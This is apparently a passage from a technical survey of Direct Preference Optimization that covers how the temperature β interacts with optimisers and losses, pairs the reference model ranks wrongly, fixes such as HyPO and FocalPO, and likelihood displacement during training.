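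The location of the peak is weak evidence for the formula, because Kruzhilov used the measured peak to estimate τ. Fitting the whole curve gives a similar value, 0.00064, but uses the same runs. The decline in the margin at larger β is a better test. The formula predicts a 22-fold fall between β = 0.0025 and β = 0.3, and the measured fall was 12-fold, so the formula gets the shape roughly right.

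The measured margins are mostly about a third of the predicted ones. Kruzhilov points out that the formula gives a ceiling for one idealised pair, whereas real margins vary widely from pair to pair. Too little training is probably another reason. He also derives a rough formula for how long a pair takes to reach its ceiling, and by that formula the run at β = 0.0025 would have needed several times as much training as it got. The runs with the smallest β probably ended while their margins were still growing slowly.

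At β = 0.001, which lies inside the "dead zone", the policy ended up further from the reference model in KL divergence than at β = 0.02, so the name is too strong. With SGD, a very small β slows learning, but a higher learning rate or a longer run can make up for it.

The model also assumes that only the force part of the gradient changes. The full gradient is the force times the sensitivity of the margin to the network's weights, and that sensitivity can grow during training. Kruzhilov's estimates imply that during the first epoch it rose by nearly 40% in one HelpSteer3 run and about 50% in another.

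A falling error weight, σ(−βΔ), does not guarantee smaller updates. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's dialogue data and found that the weight declined gradually and then levelled off, along markedly different paths for different values of β. In another comparison, the size of the whole gradient during ordinary DPO averaged 30 over the first 83 steps and 90 over the rest, even though the loss was becoming less sensitive to the margin. The researchers' own method adjusts β during training to stop the weight from fading.

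### Equal losses, different models

The DPO loss depends on β and the margin Δ only through their product, so the loss alone does not show how far the policy has moved. A margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313.

The HelpSteer3 sweep contains a more extreme case. A pair at the average margin would have a loss of 0.52 in the β = 0.0025 run and 0.02 in the β = 0.3 run. The lower loss makes the second run look much more successful, although its policy had barely moved.

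Kruzhilov demonstrates the problem by training the same 4-billion-parameter model with SGD on UltraFeedback under two settings. The second doubles β and halves the learning rate, so their product is unchanged. The table gives averages over four repetitions after six epochs.

| | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Validation loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
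| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, length-controlled | 48.6% | 62.4% |

AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and the length-controlled score corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. The judge here was Qwen2.5-14B, so these percentages are not comparable with scores from the benchmark's usual judge. From the first epoch onwards, the two validation losses never differed by more than about 0.005, while the KL divergence was 2.9 to 4.1 times as large at β = 0.01. The loss curves therefore did not show that one model was 14 points better than the other.

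The losses match because the error weight shrinks as βΔ grows. With the learning rate times β held fixed, both margins start growing at the same speed, so βΔ initially grows twice as fast at β = 0.02. That run's loss therefore falls sooner, and after half an epoch it was 0.566, against 0.573 for the β = 0.01 run. But its error weight also shrinks sooner, which slows the growth of its margin. The β = 0.01 run then catches up in βΔ, which requires a margin twice as large.

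The validation losses of different runs often match, but not always. On HelpSteer3, two runs with matching losses differed about tenfold in KL, and on a 3-billion-parameter model from another family the difference was six- to eightfold. On the noisier Anthropic dialogue data, the validation losses matched less closely, differing by up to 0.03.

Comparing values of β therefore requires a measure whose formula does not include β, such as KL divergence. Kruzhilov also evaluates every run with the same loss, −log σ of the policy's own log-likelihood gap, which omits β. This loss makes the runs comparable but does not measure the quality of their outputs. In the HelpSteer3 sweep, it was lowest at about the β that moved the policy furthest from the reference model.

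### Dividing the loss by β

Kruzhilov proposes a small change that separates the two roles of β. Subtract log 2 from the DPO loss, so that it starts at zero, and divide the result by β:

(1/β) log((1 + e^(−βΔ)) / 2)

This is the centred-softplus loss, named after the softplus function log(1 + eˣ). Subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number do not move the minimum, so for any positive β the new loss favours exactly the same policies as DPO. The force becomes

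σ(−βΔ)

and starts at one half whatever the value of β. At a margin of −10 it is 0.73 for β = 0.1 and 0.99 for β = 0.5. A larger β still presses harder on a pair that has gone the wrong way, but by a factor of 1.4 instead of 6.8. At a margin of +10 the forces are 0.27 and 0.007, so a larger β still lets go much sooner.

With this loss the stopping rule gives

Δ_stop = (1/β) log((1 − τ)/τ)

For a fixed τ below one half, this margin falls steadily as β rises, so the usual description of β as a restraint on the policy is correct for every value of β.

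As β approaches zero, the new loss becomes −Δ/2, whose gradient with respect to Δ is the same for every pair throughout training. Apart from a constant factor, this is the unweighted objective with which Rafailov and colleagues got mostly meaningless summaries and dialogue. Kruzhilov's runs at β = 0 were less stable than his others, and he presents this case as a limit, not a recommended setting.

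The new loss is more convenient because a developer can halve β without also halving the size of the first updates, but it does not make the model better. Under SGD, it gives the same updates with a learning rate of βη as DPO gives with a learning rate of η. Kruzhilov compared the two losses on HelpSteer3 in eight pairs of runs at β = 0.01 and found no statistically significant difference on any measure. The length-controlled win rates were 55.5% for the new loss and 54.7% for DPO.

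The problems from the previous section also remain. A pair with a single label has no finite target, and β combines the KL coefficient with the noise in the raters' judgements.

Kruzhilov also recommends the new loss because its values are comparable across β, but its lowest possible value depends on β, at −69 for β = 0.01 and −35 for β = 0.02. In a three-epoch version of the UltraFeedback comparison, the final training losses were −17.5 for β = 0.01 and −9.0 for β = 0.02. The new loss separates the two runs and gives a better idea of how far the policy has moved. However, β = 0.01 had the poorer win rate, so a developer who chose β by minimising the loss would have chosen the worse model.

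Most variants of DPO also multiply the gradient by β. In IPO, the gradient of the squared loss is instead proportional to 1/β at the start of training, so halving β doubles the first update. Advice about β and the learning rate therefore does not carry over between DPO and IPO.

### What Adam-type optimisers hide

People usually train language models with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser, rather than plain SGD. AdamW keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of the squared gradient. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so a parameter whose gradients are all small can still receive a full-sized update.

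Suppose every gradient contains a factor β. The running average then contains β too, and so does the square root of the average square, so the two cancel. The cancellation would be exact but for a tiny constant ε, normally 10⁻⁸, which the optimiser adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Write h for the gradient without its factor of β, m for the running average of h, and s for the square root of the running average of h². The update is then

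−η m / (s + ε/β)

where η is the learning rate. β matters to the size of the step only when ε/β is not small compared with s.

Kruzhilov estimates the β at which this constant halves the step. At the start of training, it was about 0.0000007 for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback and 0.00001 for the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 on the Anthropic data. Both figures fell by at least a factor of ten as the gradients grew. The β values normally used, from about 0.01 to 0.2, are thousands of times larger, so AdamW removes the multiplier almost completely.

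Runs with AdamW show the same suppression, but only when β is extremely small. On UltraFeedback, the policy stayed close to the reference model with β at 10⁻⁶ or below, but learned clearly at 0.001. The constant ε may not fully explain this. Kruzhilov estimates that the first steps at β = 10⁻⁶ should still have been about 60% of full size, which is hardly small enough to stop a model from learning. But the estimate uses an average gradient, and gradients differ greatly between parameters, so ε may have suppressed the updates to many parameters much more.

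AdamW should also offset some of the fading in the error weights. If the weights of all pairs shrink together, the optimiser rescales the smaller gradient, just as it does when β is smaller. It cannot change the balance between pairs, because it receives only their combined gradient. When β is large, pairs with negative margins dominate that gradient and pairs with large positive margins contribute almost nothing, whereas all pairs contribute about equally when β is small.

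This explains much of the disagreement about β. In a typical AdamW run, lower values are more aggressive, as *TrueBrief* and Roitman's guide describe. The steps start at about the same size, but the loss keeps correcting pairs whose gradients would have become small under a larger β. With SGD and a fixed learning rate, larger values give stronger updates at the start. The description by He and colleagues also holds within their own method, even under AdamW, because pairs with different values of β contribute to a single gradient and the optimiser cannot cancel the differences between them.

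In *GAW-PO*, standard DPO performed best at about β = 0.02, deteriorated sharply below that, and lost almost all its performance at the smallest value tested. The runs below 0.02 probably failed because the model moved too far from the reference model. If the updates had been too small, the model would have stayed close to the reference and kept most of its abilities.

The positions Kruzhilov reports for the dead zone and the peak are not a direct guide to choosing β. He trained only LoRA adapters, on four models with at most about 4 billion parameters, and his formula reduces the whole run to the margin of one pair. A different learning rate would also have moved both positions. The proportionality between β and the initial SGD gradient is much more general, because it follows from the loss itself and so holds for a model of any size.

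## Pairs that the starting model ranks the wrong way round

A pair's loss falls as its margin grows, even if the policy still favours the rejected response. When the reference model already favours the chosen response, a larger margin only widens a correct gap. But if it favours the rejected one, the policy won't rank the pair correctly until the margin is large enough to outweigh the reference model's preference, and training often ends before then.

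### How far the margin has to move

Let c be the reference model's log-likelihood for the rejected response minus its log-likelihood for the chosen one. The unit is the nat, the unit of natural logarithms, so an error of c nats makes the rejected response e^c times as probable as the chosen one. The reference model's gap is −c, and Δ is the policy's gap minus the reference model's, so

policy's gap = Δ − c

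The policy therefore ranks the pair correctly (counting a tie as correct) exactly when Δ ≥ c. The required margin c does not depend on the temperature β, although β influences whether training reaches it.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues prove an equivalent condition on the loss. Since −log σ(βΔ) falls steadily as Δ grows, Δ is at least c exactly when

loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

In the worked pair from the section on logistic regression, c is 5 and β is 0.1, so the loss has to fall below 0.474 before the policy ranks the pair correctly. Midway through training, Δ is 3 and the loss is 0.554. The implicit reward is already higher for the chosen response, but the policy still makes the rejected one about 7.4 (e²) times as probable. At the later stage, Δ is 7 and the loss is 0.403, so the policy ranks the pair correctly.

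The table gives the loss at which the ranking reverses for other errors and temperatures.

| Error c | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 0.668 | 0.474 | 0.079 |
| 20 nats | 0.598 | 0.127 | 0.00005 |
| 100 nats | 0.313 | 0.00005 | 2 × 10⁻²² |

Chen and colleagues conclude that correcting even a mild error requires a very low loss, but this is an exaggeration at β = 0.01. Reversal is hard because the optimum may lie short of c, or because training may stop short of the optimum. The very small losses on the right do not by themselves make it harder, because the required margin is the same across each row and a larger β assigns a lower loss to that margin.

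### The largest error that the optimum corrects

When several raters have judged each pair, the loss is lowest at the target margin log(α / (1 − α)) / β, where α is the share who prefer the chosen response. The optimal policy corrects an error only if this target exceeds c, so the largest error it can correct is

c = log(α / (1 − α)) / β

With α = 0.7, correcting the worked pair's error of 5 nats requires β below about 0.17, and an error of 20 nats requires β below about 0.042. With α = 0.9, the limits are 0.44 and 0.11. At β = 0.2 and α = 0.7, even perfect training would stop at a margin of 4.2, and the policy would still make the rejected response about twice as probable as the chosen one. Training would stop there because, under the penalised objective, the remaining improvement isn't worth the extra divergence from the reference model.

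IPO, the squared-error variant, has a lower ceiling because its target never exceeds 1/(2β), which is 5 nats at β = 0.1. Perfect training on a unanimous pair would therefore bring the worked example only to a tie. The ordinary DPO loss sets no ceiling for a pair with one label, so the limit depends on the length of training. Under Kruzhilov's stopping rule and estimated tolerance, that limit is about 51 nats at β = 0.1.

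Yang and colleagues derive the same limit in terms of rewards and report that 45.5% of pairs lie beyond it for Llama 3 8B Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback, with β = 0.1. This share depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. The optimum shifted the average pair's gap by only 0.20 nats, which implies an average reward difference of 0.02, equivalent to raters splitting 50.5 to 49.5. The reference model's gaps had a much larger standard deviation of 46.7 nats, so the 45.5% is essentially the share of pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly.

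A more realistic reward scale would lower the figure, but not by much at this β. If every preference were a 73% majority and the gaps followed a bell curve with the reported spread, the optimum would add 10 nats to each gap and leave about 37% of pairs in the wrong order. At β = 0.01, it would add 100 nats and leave about 1% in the wrong order.

### How often training reverses a ranking

Chen and colleagues followed individual pairs through training. They fine-tuned GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue dataset, and then ran DPO on the same dataset with three random seeds per model. The two smaller models trained for five passes through the data and Llama 2 for one. They chose the settings by a search on a single seed, which for the smaller models included β values of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. Llama 2 always used a β of 0.1. They then sorted 1,000 training pairs by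 whether the reference model ranked them correctly and whether the current policy did.

In one Pythia 2.8B run, the model had learned to rank correctly fewer than 10% of the training pairs it initially ranked wrongly when the validation loss reached its minimum. The training loss had fallen throughout, mainly because margins grew on pairs that were ranked correctly from the start. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the validation loss had begun to rise. Because these were training pairs, a failure to generalise cannot explain the result. The experiment used only the tuned settings, so it does not show how β affects the share of pairs corrected.

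Training also turned some correct rankings into wrong ones. Gopalan and colleagues use a three-response example to show one way this can happen. When most comparisons leave out the best response, DPO can rank it last.

In one of the hardest pairs in HH-RLHF, a user who has been asking about VPN services decides to check a review site. The chosen response is a long paragraph of further advice, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." Pythia 2.8B's error on this pair is 458 nats, mostly because the chosen response is much longer. After training, the average loss on the pair was 3.05. A loss above 0.693 means a negative margin, so training had on the whole moved this pair in the wrong direction.

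Released models show the same lack of change in how they rank pairs. Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of two models before and after their developers applied DPO.

| Model | HH-RLHF test set | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B | 46.7% → 46.1% | 41.9% → 42.1% |
| Zephyr 7B | 46.2% → 46.5% | 41.5% → 42.1% |

Averaging the log-likelihood over tokens removes much of the effect of length and raises the figures to between 49% and 55%, but DPO still changes each by at most 1.4 points. The tuned models stayed below 60% on both measures for most of the datasets in the study. The exception was a synthetic dataset on which the models already did well before DPO.

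These figures are far below what perfect training would achieve. The median ideal accuracy of 99% given earlier for Zephyr, across β from 0.01 to 10 on AlpacaFarm, is the same for Tulu 2 and Llama 2 Chat. The lowest ideal accuracies are hard to reconcile with the formula. Chen and colleagues treat a unanimous vote as odds of about 1,000 to 1, which at β = 10 moves a pair by only 0.69 nats, yet the lowest ideal accuracy they report for Zephyr is 90%. This problem does not affect the conclusion for Zephyr, because its developers used β = 0.01, at which even a three-to-one vote gives a target of 110 nats, enough to reverse most errors.

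This is consistent with Im and Li's proof that, under certain conditions, DPO classifies every training pair correctly within a finite number of steps, because they count a pair as correct when Δ is above zero. This measure is called reward accuracy, and a model can score 100% on it without correcting any ranking errors. Chen and colleagues prefer ranking accuracy because a model generates text from its own probabilities, not from their ratio to the reference model's.

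More recent results are mixed. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) reports ranking accuracies between 65% and 82% for four DPO models on UltraFeedback, the dataset that supplied their training prompts. On RM-Bench, which tests finer distinctions, the same kinds of model scored only 53% to 56%. They were right about 90% of the time when the better response also had the better style, but only 13% to 19% when it had the worse style.

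### Ranking accuracy and the quality of outputs

The main objection is that a correct ranking does not necessarily produce better text, and Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality. In the VPN pair, a good model should give the paragraph of advice a much lower probability than "You're welcome", because there are countless good paragraphs of advice and only a few ways to write the short reply. Forcing the model to rank this particular paragraph higher would amount to making it memorise the paragraph.

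A model can also rank pairs correctly and still produce bad outputs. In the "Canberra" example, most of the probability could move to an answer missing from the pairs. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs a similar case with three answers, in which the missing one is by far the worst. The policy ranks the recorded pair correctly but usually generates the worst answer.

A model's outputs can also improve even if DPO does not reverse its wrong rankings. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, DPO raised a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 6.2% to 18.2%. In separate experiments, DPO barely changed how the released Zephyr and Tulu models ranked pairs. Together, these results suggest that much of DPO's benefit comes from shifting probability among the responses a model is likely to write, few of which appear in the training pairs.

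Chen and colleagues tested the relationship directly by multiplying the reference term by a number γ:

−log σ(β(policy's gap + γc))

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary DPO, and γ = 0 removes the reference model from the loss. The largest error that the optimum corrects becomes log(α / (1 − α)) / (βγ), so halving γ doubles it, and at γ = 0 there is no limit. They trained Pythia 2.8B with nine values of γ from 0 to 2. On 500 training prompts, they measured each resulting model's ranking accuracy and how often a GPT-4 judge preferred its responses to the reference model's.

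When γ was 1.25 or more, the two measures rose and fell together. With a weaker reference term, the weights moved further from their starting point, and ranking accuracy rose while the win rate fell. Within a single ordinary DPO run, both measures also improved at first, but then the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising, even though the loss on test data was still falling. Correcting more ranking errors is therefore a reasonable aim only while the model stays close to the reference model. The evidence for where this change occurs comes from one model size and one dataset.

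### Changing the reference term

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 aim to correct wrongly ranked pairs more strongly. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the term "premature satisfaction" for the way a pair's error weight starts to shrink while the policy still favours the rejected response. Their method, HyPO, replaces the reference model's gap with zero whenever that gap is negative. Pairs that the reference model ranks correctly keep their DPO loss, while the loss for a wrongly ranked pair becomes −log σ(β × policy's gap). If more than half of the labels favour one response, the optimal policy then ranks the pair correctly, however large the reference model's error.

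In a controlled comparison on Llama 3 8B with β = 0.01, HyPO raised ranking accuracy on held-out pairs from 55.9% to 60.4%. A judge preferred its responses to DPO's 55.9% of the time. The published benchmark scores are higher because those runs also used a stronger reference model and required an extra margin of 10. In an ablation on Llama 3, replacing the negative gaps accounted for about half of the improvement over DPO.

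Fading weights explain less of this change than the term "premature satisfaction" suggests. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the term with β = 1, where a pair that started wrong by 3 nats and is still wrong by 1 has a weight of 0.12. At the β of 0.01 used in the comparison, its weight is 0.495. At that β, a pair that starts wrong by 100 nats has a DPO weight of 0.27 by the time its ranking is corrected, compared with 0.5 under HyPO. Most of the change must therefore come from pairs with very large errors, which in the examples from HH-RLHF are pairs with a long chosen response.

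DPO still has to correct many wrongly ranked pairs when it starts from a stronger reference model. Yuan and colleagues found that a reference model already trained on preferences with SimPO still ranked about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs wrongly.

Yang and colleagues instead subtract an extra required margin from every pair's score, proportional to 1/π_ref(y_w | x) + 1/π_ref(y_l | x). For the worked pair, this sum is about 3.5 × 10¹⁹. If applied literally, the formula would fix the error weight at 1 and turn the loss into the unweighted objective that produced meaningless text in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. Yang and colleagues' experiments worked well, so their code presumably uses likelihoods on a less extreme scale, such as per-token averages.

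To test the method, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data and used the result as the reference model. The share of wrongly ranked pairs rose to between 53% and 60%. DPO then reached length-controlled win rates of 15% to 17%, against 24% to 28% for their method. The fine-tuned model was also the starting policy, so DPO's low win rates may be partly due to a worse starting point rather than the reference term in the loss.

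They also tried replacing negative reference gaps with zero, which is HyPO's central change. With an undamaged reference model, this scored 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for their own method. The comparison did not include an ordinary DPO run, so it does not show that the replacement is worse than DPO.

Deng and colleagues drop the reference model and give each pair its own required margin. The margin is zero for pairs above the average of their training batch and grows the further a pair falls below it. This method's average RM-Bench accuracy was 2 to 4 points higher than DPO's. They argue that pairs the model already ranks correctly should receive no extra margin, but their ablation only partly supports this. Removing that rule lowered the length-controlled win rate of one Llama 3 model from 26.3% to 22.3% but raised that of another from 46.1% to 48.6%.

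*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) keeps the DPO loss unchanged and adds a penalty on the answer the reference model produces by taking the most probable token at each step. The penalty applies only while the policy ranks the pair wrongly. In the worked example, it would apply at Δ = 3 but not at Δ = 7.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason to require a margin. It proves that minimising DPO-type losses does not guarantee a lower ranking error when the model's scores cannot change abruptly between similar responses, as is typical of neural networks. Enforcing a margin restores the guarantee. The bound by Wills and colleagues seems to contradict this result, but it assumes a loss close to the lowest any predictor could achieve, which a limited network may never reach.

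### When the label is the mistake

All these repairs assume that the label is right and the reference model is wrong. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that when the label is wrong and the reference model ranks the pair correctly, HyPO trains the model towards the wrong ranking more strongly than DPO does.

*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and reduces the influence of pairs that the model gets wrong. It multiplies the loss by p^0.05, where p is the predicted preference σ(βΔ). This lowers the weight of a pair with p = 0.1 from 0.90 to 0.71 and barely changes the weight of a pair with p = 0.9. On AlpacaEval 2, it raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 48.2% with DPO to 54.7%. A version that emphasised the wrong pairs did worse than DPO, but it also changed the weights much more strongly. It multiplied the loss by 1 − p, which cuts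 the weight at p = 0.9 from 0.10 to 0.02, so it may have failed because it neglected pairs the model already ranked correctly.

*FocalPO* and HyPO conflict less than they appear to, because they define a wrong pair differently. In *FocalPO* a pair is wrong when Δ is negative, meaning that training has made the chosen response less likely relative to the rejected one, while in HyPO it is wrong when the reference model favours the rejected response. The worked pair at Δ = 3 is therefore right in *FocalPO*, even though the policy still ranks it wrongly. A negative margin after some training suggests that a pair conflicts with similar pairs, as a bad label would cause it to, whereas a wrong ranking at the start may only mean that the chosen response is long.

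*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on this suspicion by keeping pairs at full weight when the model's ranking matches the label and reducing their weight when it doesn't. In simulations with known label flips, the method mainly reduced the weight of the flipped pairs, and it estimated the true preferences more accurately than the methods it was compared with. It would be a poor choice when the labels are clean and training is meant to correct the model's errors, because it would reduce the weight of the pairs that reveal those errors.

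### Refreshed reference models

Another approach is to let the reference model change during training. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) introduced two ways to do this. The soft update moves the reference model's weights a fraction of the way towards the policy's at every step, and the hard update replaces the reference model with the current policy at fixed intervals.

A hard update resets Δ to zero and every error weight to one half, but keeps the progress the policy has made. If it came midway through training on the worked pair, the remaining error would be 2 nats instead of 5. The target margin then applies again from the new starting point. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.1, each round of training to the optimum adds 8.47 nats, so correcting an error of 20 nats takes three rounds, and one round would not be enough.

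Lowering β can give the same result without updating the reference model. Each round, if trained to its optimum, multiplies the policy's probabilities by exp(r/β) before rescaling. After k rounds they have been multiplied by exp(kr/β), which is the optimum for a temperature of β/k. Three rounds at β = 0.1 therefore produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.033, and loosen the tie to the original model just as much.

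Updating the reference model very frequently is even riskier. If the policy replaced the reference model at every step, the margin would always be zero and every weight would stay at one half, which again gives Rafailov and colleagues' unweighted objective. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025), which applies DPO to image generators, found that plain periodic updates could leave a model unable to produce plausible images. To prevent this, it limits how far the updated reference model can move from the original.

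*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* argues for refreshing the reference model on the grounds that a frozen one makes gradients fade faster than having none. For a given policy gap, this is true only of pairs with c above zero, which the reference model ranks the wrong way round. On pairs it ranks correctly, subtracting its gap lowers the score and keeps the gradient weight higher.

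Refreshing the reference model seems to help in practice. The survey by Liu and colleagues cites a comparison in which a changing reference model did better than a fixed one. In Yuan and colleagues' benchmarks, the 2024 method had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO in all four settings, by 1.4 to 7.5 points. Both methods were tested with only two values of β, 0.01 and 0.1, so a lower β might have narrowed the gap for ordinary DPO.

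## What happens to the likelihood of each response

The DPO loss depends on the two log-likelihoods only through their difference, so training can lower the loss while both responses become less likely. In the worked pair, the log-likelihoods started at −45 for the chosen response and −40 for the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the last three rows of the table have the same margin and loss.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Δ | Loss |
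|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −45 | −40 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −44 | −46 | 7 | 0.403 |
| Both rise | −37 | −39 | 7 | 0.403 |
| Both fall | −55 | −57 | 7 | 0.403 |

In the last row, the policy ranks the pair correctly, although the chosen response is about 22,000 times (e¹⁰) less likely than at the start. The probability of that exact text was only about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to begin with, so the absolute decrease is tiny, but the change matters at the token level. If the response has 50 tokens, the probability of a typical one has fallen from 0.41 to 0.33. At each position, the lost probability goes to other tokens, which lead to responses outside the pair.

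The DPO loss can fall while the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses also falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. They call it benign when the probability moves to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a tendency for the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses to go to zero, but they can also rise. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, tracked two models on a dataset of Reddit summaries. Both likelihoods rose overall in Mistral 7B and fell in Llama 3 8B.

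### Overlapping gradients

Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-likelihoods with respect to the weights. A step of gradient descent on one pair moves the weights by C(g_w − g_l), where C = ηβσ(−βΔ) and η is the learning rate. For a small step, each log-likelihood changes by the dot product of its own gradient with that movement:

change in log π_θ(y_w | x) ≈ C(‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l)

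change in log π_θ(y_l | x) ≈ C(g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

The dot product g_w · g_l measures how much a step that raises the likelihood of one response also raises the likelihood of the other. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the margin, C‖g_w − g_l‖². This is never negative, so a small step on a pair never narrows its margin, but it may make the preferred response less likely or the rejected one more likely.

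| ‖g_w‖² | ‖g_l‖² | g_w · g_l | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 1 | +3C | −8C | +11C |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −C | −4C | +3C |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4C | +C | +3C |

Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement. They often found that the rejected response had the larger gradient, as in the second row, which is why both likelihoods often fall together. In simplified settings, they prove that the overlap grows as the two responses share more tokens.

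Pairs that differ by only a few tokens are an extreme case. Suppose the chosen response contains "7 × 8 = 56, so the total is" and the rejected one "7 × 8 = 54, so the total is". The tokens before the differing number have the same context in both responses, so their contributions to the loss cancel. After the number, the loss raises the likelihood of "so the total is" following 56 and lowers the likelihood of the same words following 54. The network represents these two contexts almost identically, so the two effects nearly cancel, and the remainder may lower the likelihood of the chosen response. *Smaug* (Pal et al., 2024) reported such falls on datasets whose pairs were only a few edits apart, according to Yuan and colleagues.

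The number of edits is a poor predictor in ordinary preference data, however. Razin and colleagues propose a different measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. For each response they add up the vectors with which the network represents the text before each token. With H_w and H_l for the two sums, the score is

H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

This score has the same form as the chosen response's change in the first equation, with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts a fall in the chosen response's likelihood. They trained three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from five score levels. In every model, the chosen likelihood fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in low-scoring groups. When they grouped the pairs by edit distance instead, it rose in almost every group.

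The formula suggests a reason. When the two responses are nearly identical, H_l is close to H_w, so the score is close to zero. The score can be far higher when the rejected response is much longer than the chosen one, because H_l then sums more vectors, which mostly point in similar directions. Razin and colleagues found that the rejected response was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs.

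### Where the probability goes

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A gradient step that makes one token less likely lowers its logit and raises every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely of the other tokens gains most. The table shows a step of size 1 that pushes down only token D.

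| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 |

A gains ten percentage points, nearly all from B and C, while D loses less than one. Ren and Sutherland's *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024) calls this the squeezing effect. It is stronger when the rejected token already has a low probability and when one token dominates the distribution. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces squeezing in vision-language models to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) uses the term "valley collapse" for the especially severe drop in the likelihood of responses that were already unlikely.

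Squeezing alone does not explain why the likelihood of the chosen response falls. If both responses were single tokens and training could adjust each logit freely, the upward push on the chosen token would cancel the side effects of the downward push on the rejected one. The chosen logit would rise, the rejected logit would fall and the others would not change, so the chosen token would always become more likely. In longer responses, this cancellation ends after the first token where the two responses differ. From then on, only the downward push acts in the rejected response's contexts, and its effects can spread to similar contexts through the shared weights. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the squeezing effect becomes more complicated when both pushes operate.

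Their experiments used 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback and models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and other text. The responses they tracked all became less likely during DPO, though paraphrases of the rejected response fell faster than paraphrases of the chosen one. To find where the probability had gone, they summed the log-probabilities of the model's most likely next token at each position of the chosen response. The sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The distribution had become more peaked, which may explain why models sometimes start repeating phrases. But the most likely tokens at successive positions need not form a sentence, so the measurement does not identify a complete response that became more likely.

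The loss can also move probability to a token with the opposite meaning to the preferred one. A model computes each logit as the dot product of a vector for the context and a vector for the token. Suppose the token vectors are (1, 2) for "No", (0, 3) for "Never" and (1, −2) for "Yes", where the second number roughly measures negation. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the context vector along the difference between them, (1, −1). A step of size 1 changes the logits by −1 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +3 for "Yes". If the probabilities were 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, they become 0.24, 0.004 and 0.76. The margin between "No" and "Never" has grown by 2, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

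Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model agreed. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers and then ran DPO on a single prompt with one-token responses. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
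|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | Forms of "Yes" and "No" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | Forms of "yes" and "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | Forms of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

With one prompt and one token per response, neither long texts nor conflicts between pairs can cause the displacement. Displacement was most harmful when the two responses meant nearly the same thing, because subtracting one response's vector from the other's then removes much of their shared meaning.

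The loss has no term for responses outside the pairs, as the "Canberra" example showed. In their 2024 study of overoptimisation, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a toy policy with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in a pair. The likelihood of the chosen responses rose at first, but after many training passes it fell, and the likelihood of the two unseen responses rose. The three Ds in the title are a drastic drop in the likelihood of rejected responses, degradation into merely suppressing rejected responses, and dispersion of likelihood to unseen responses.

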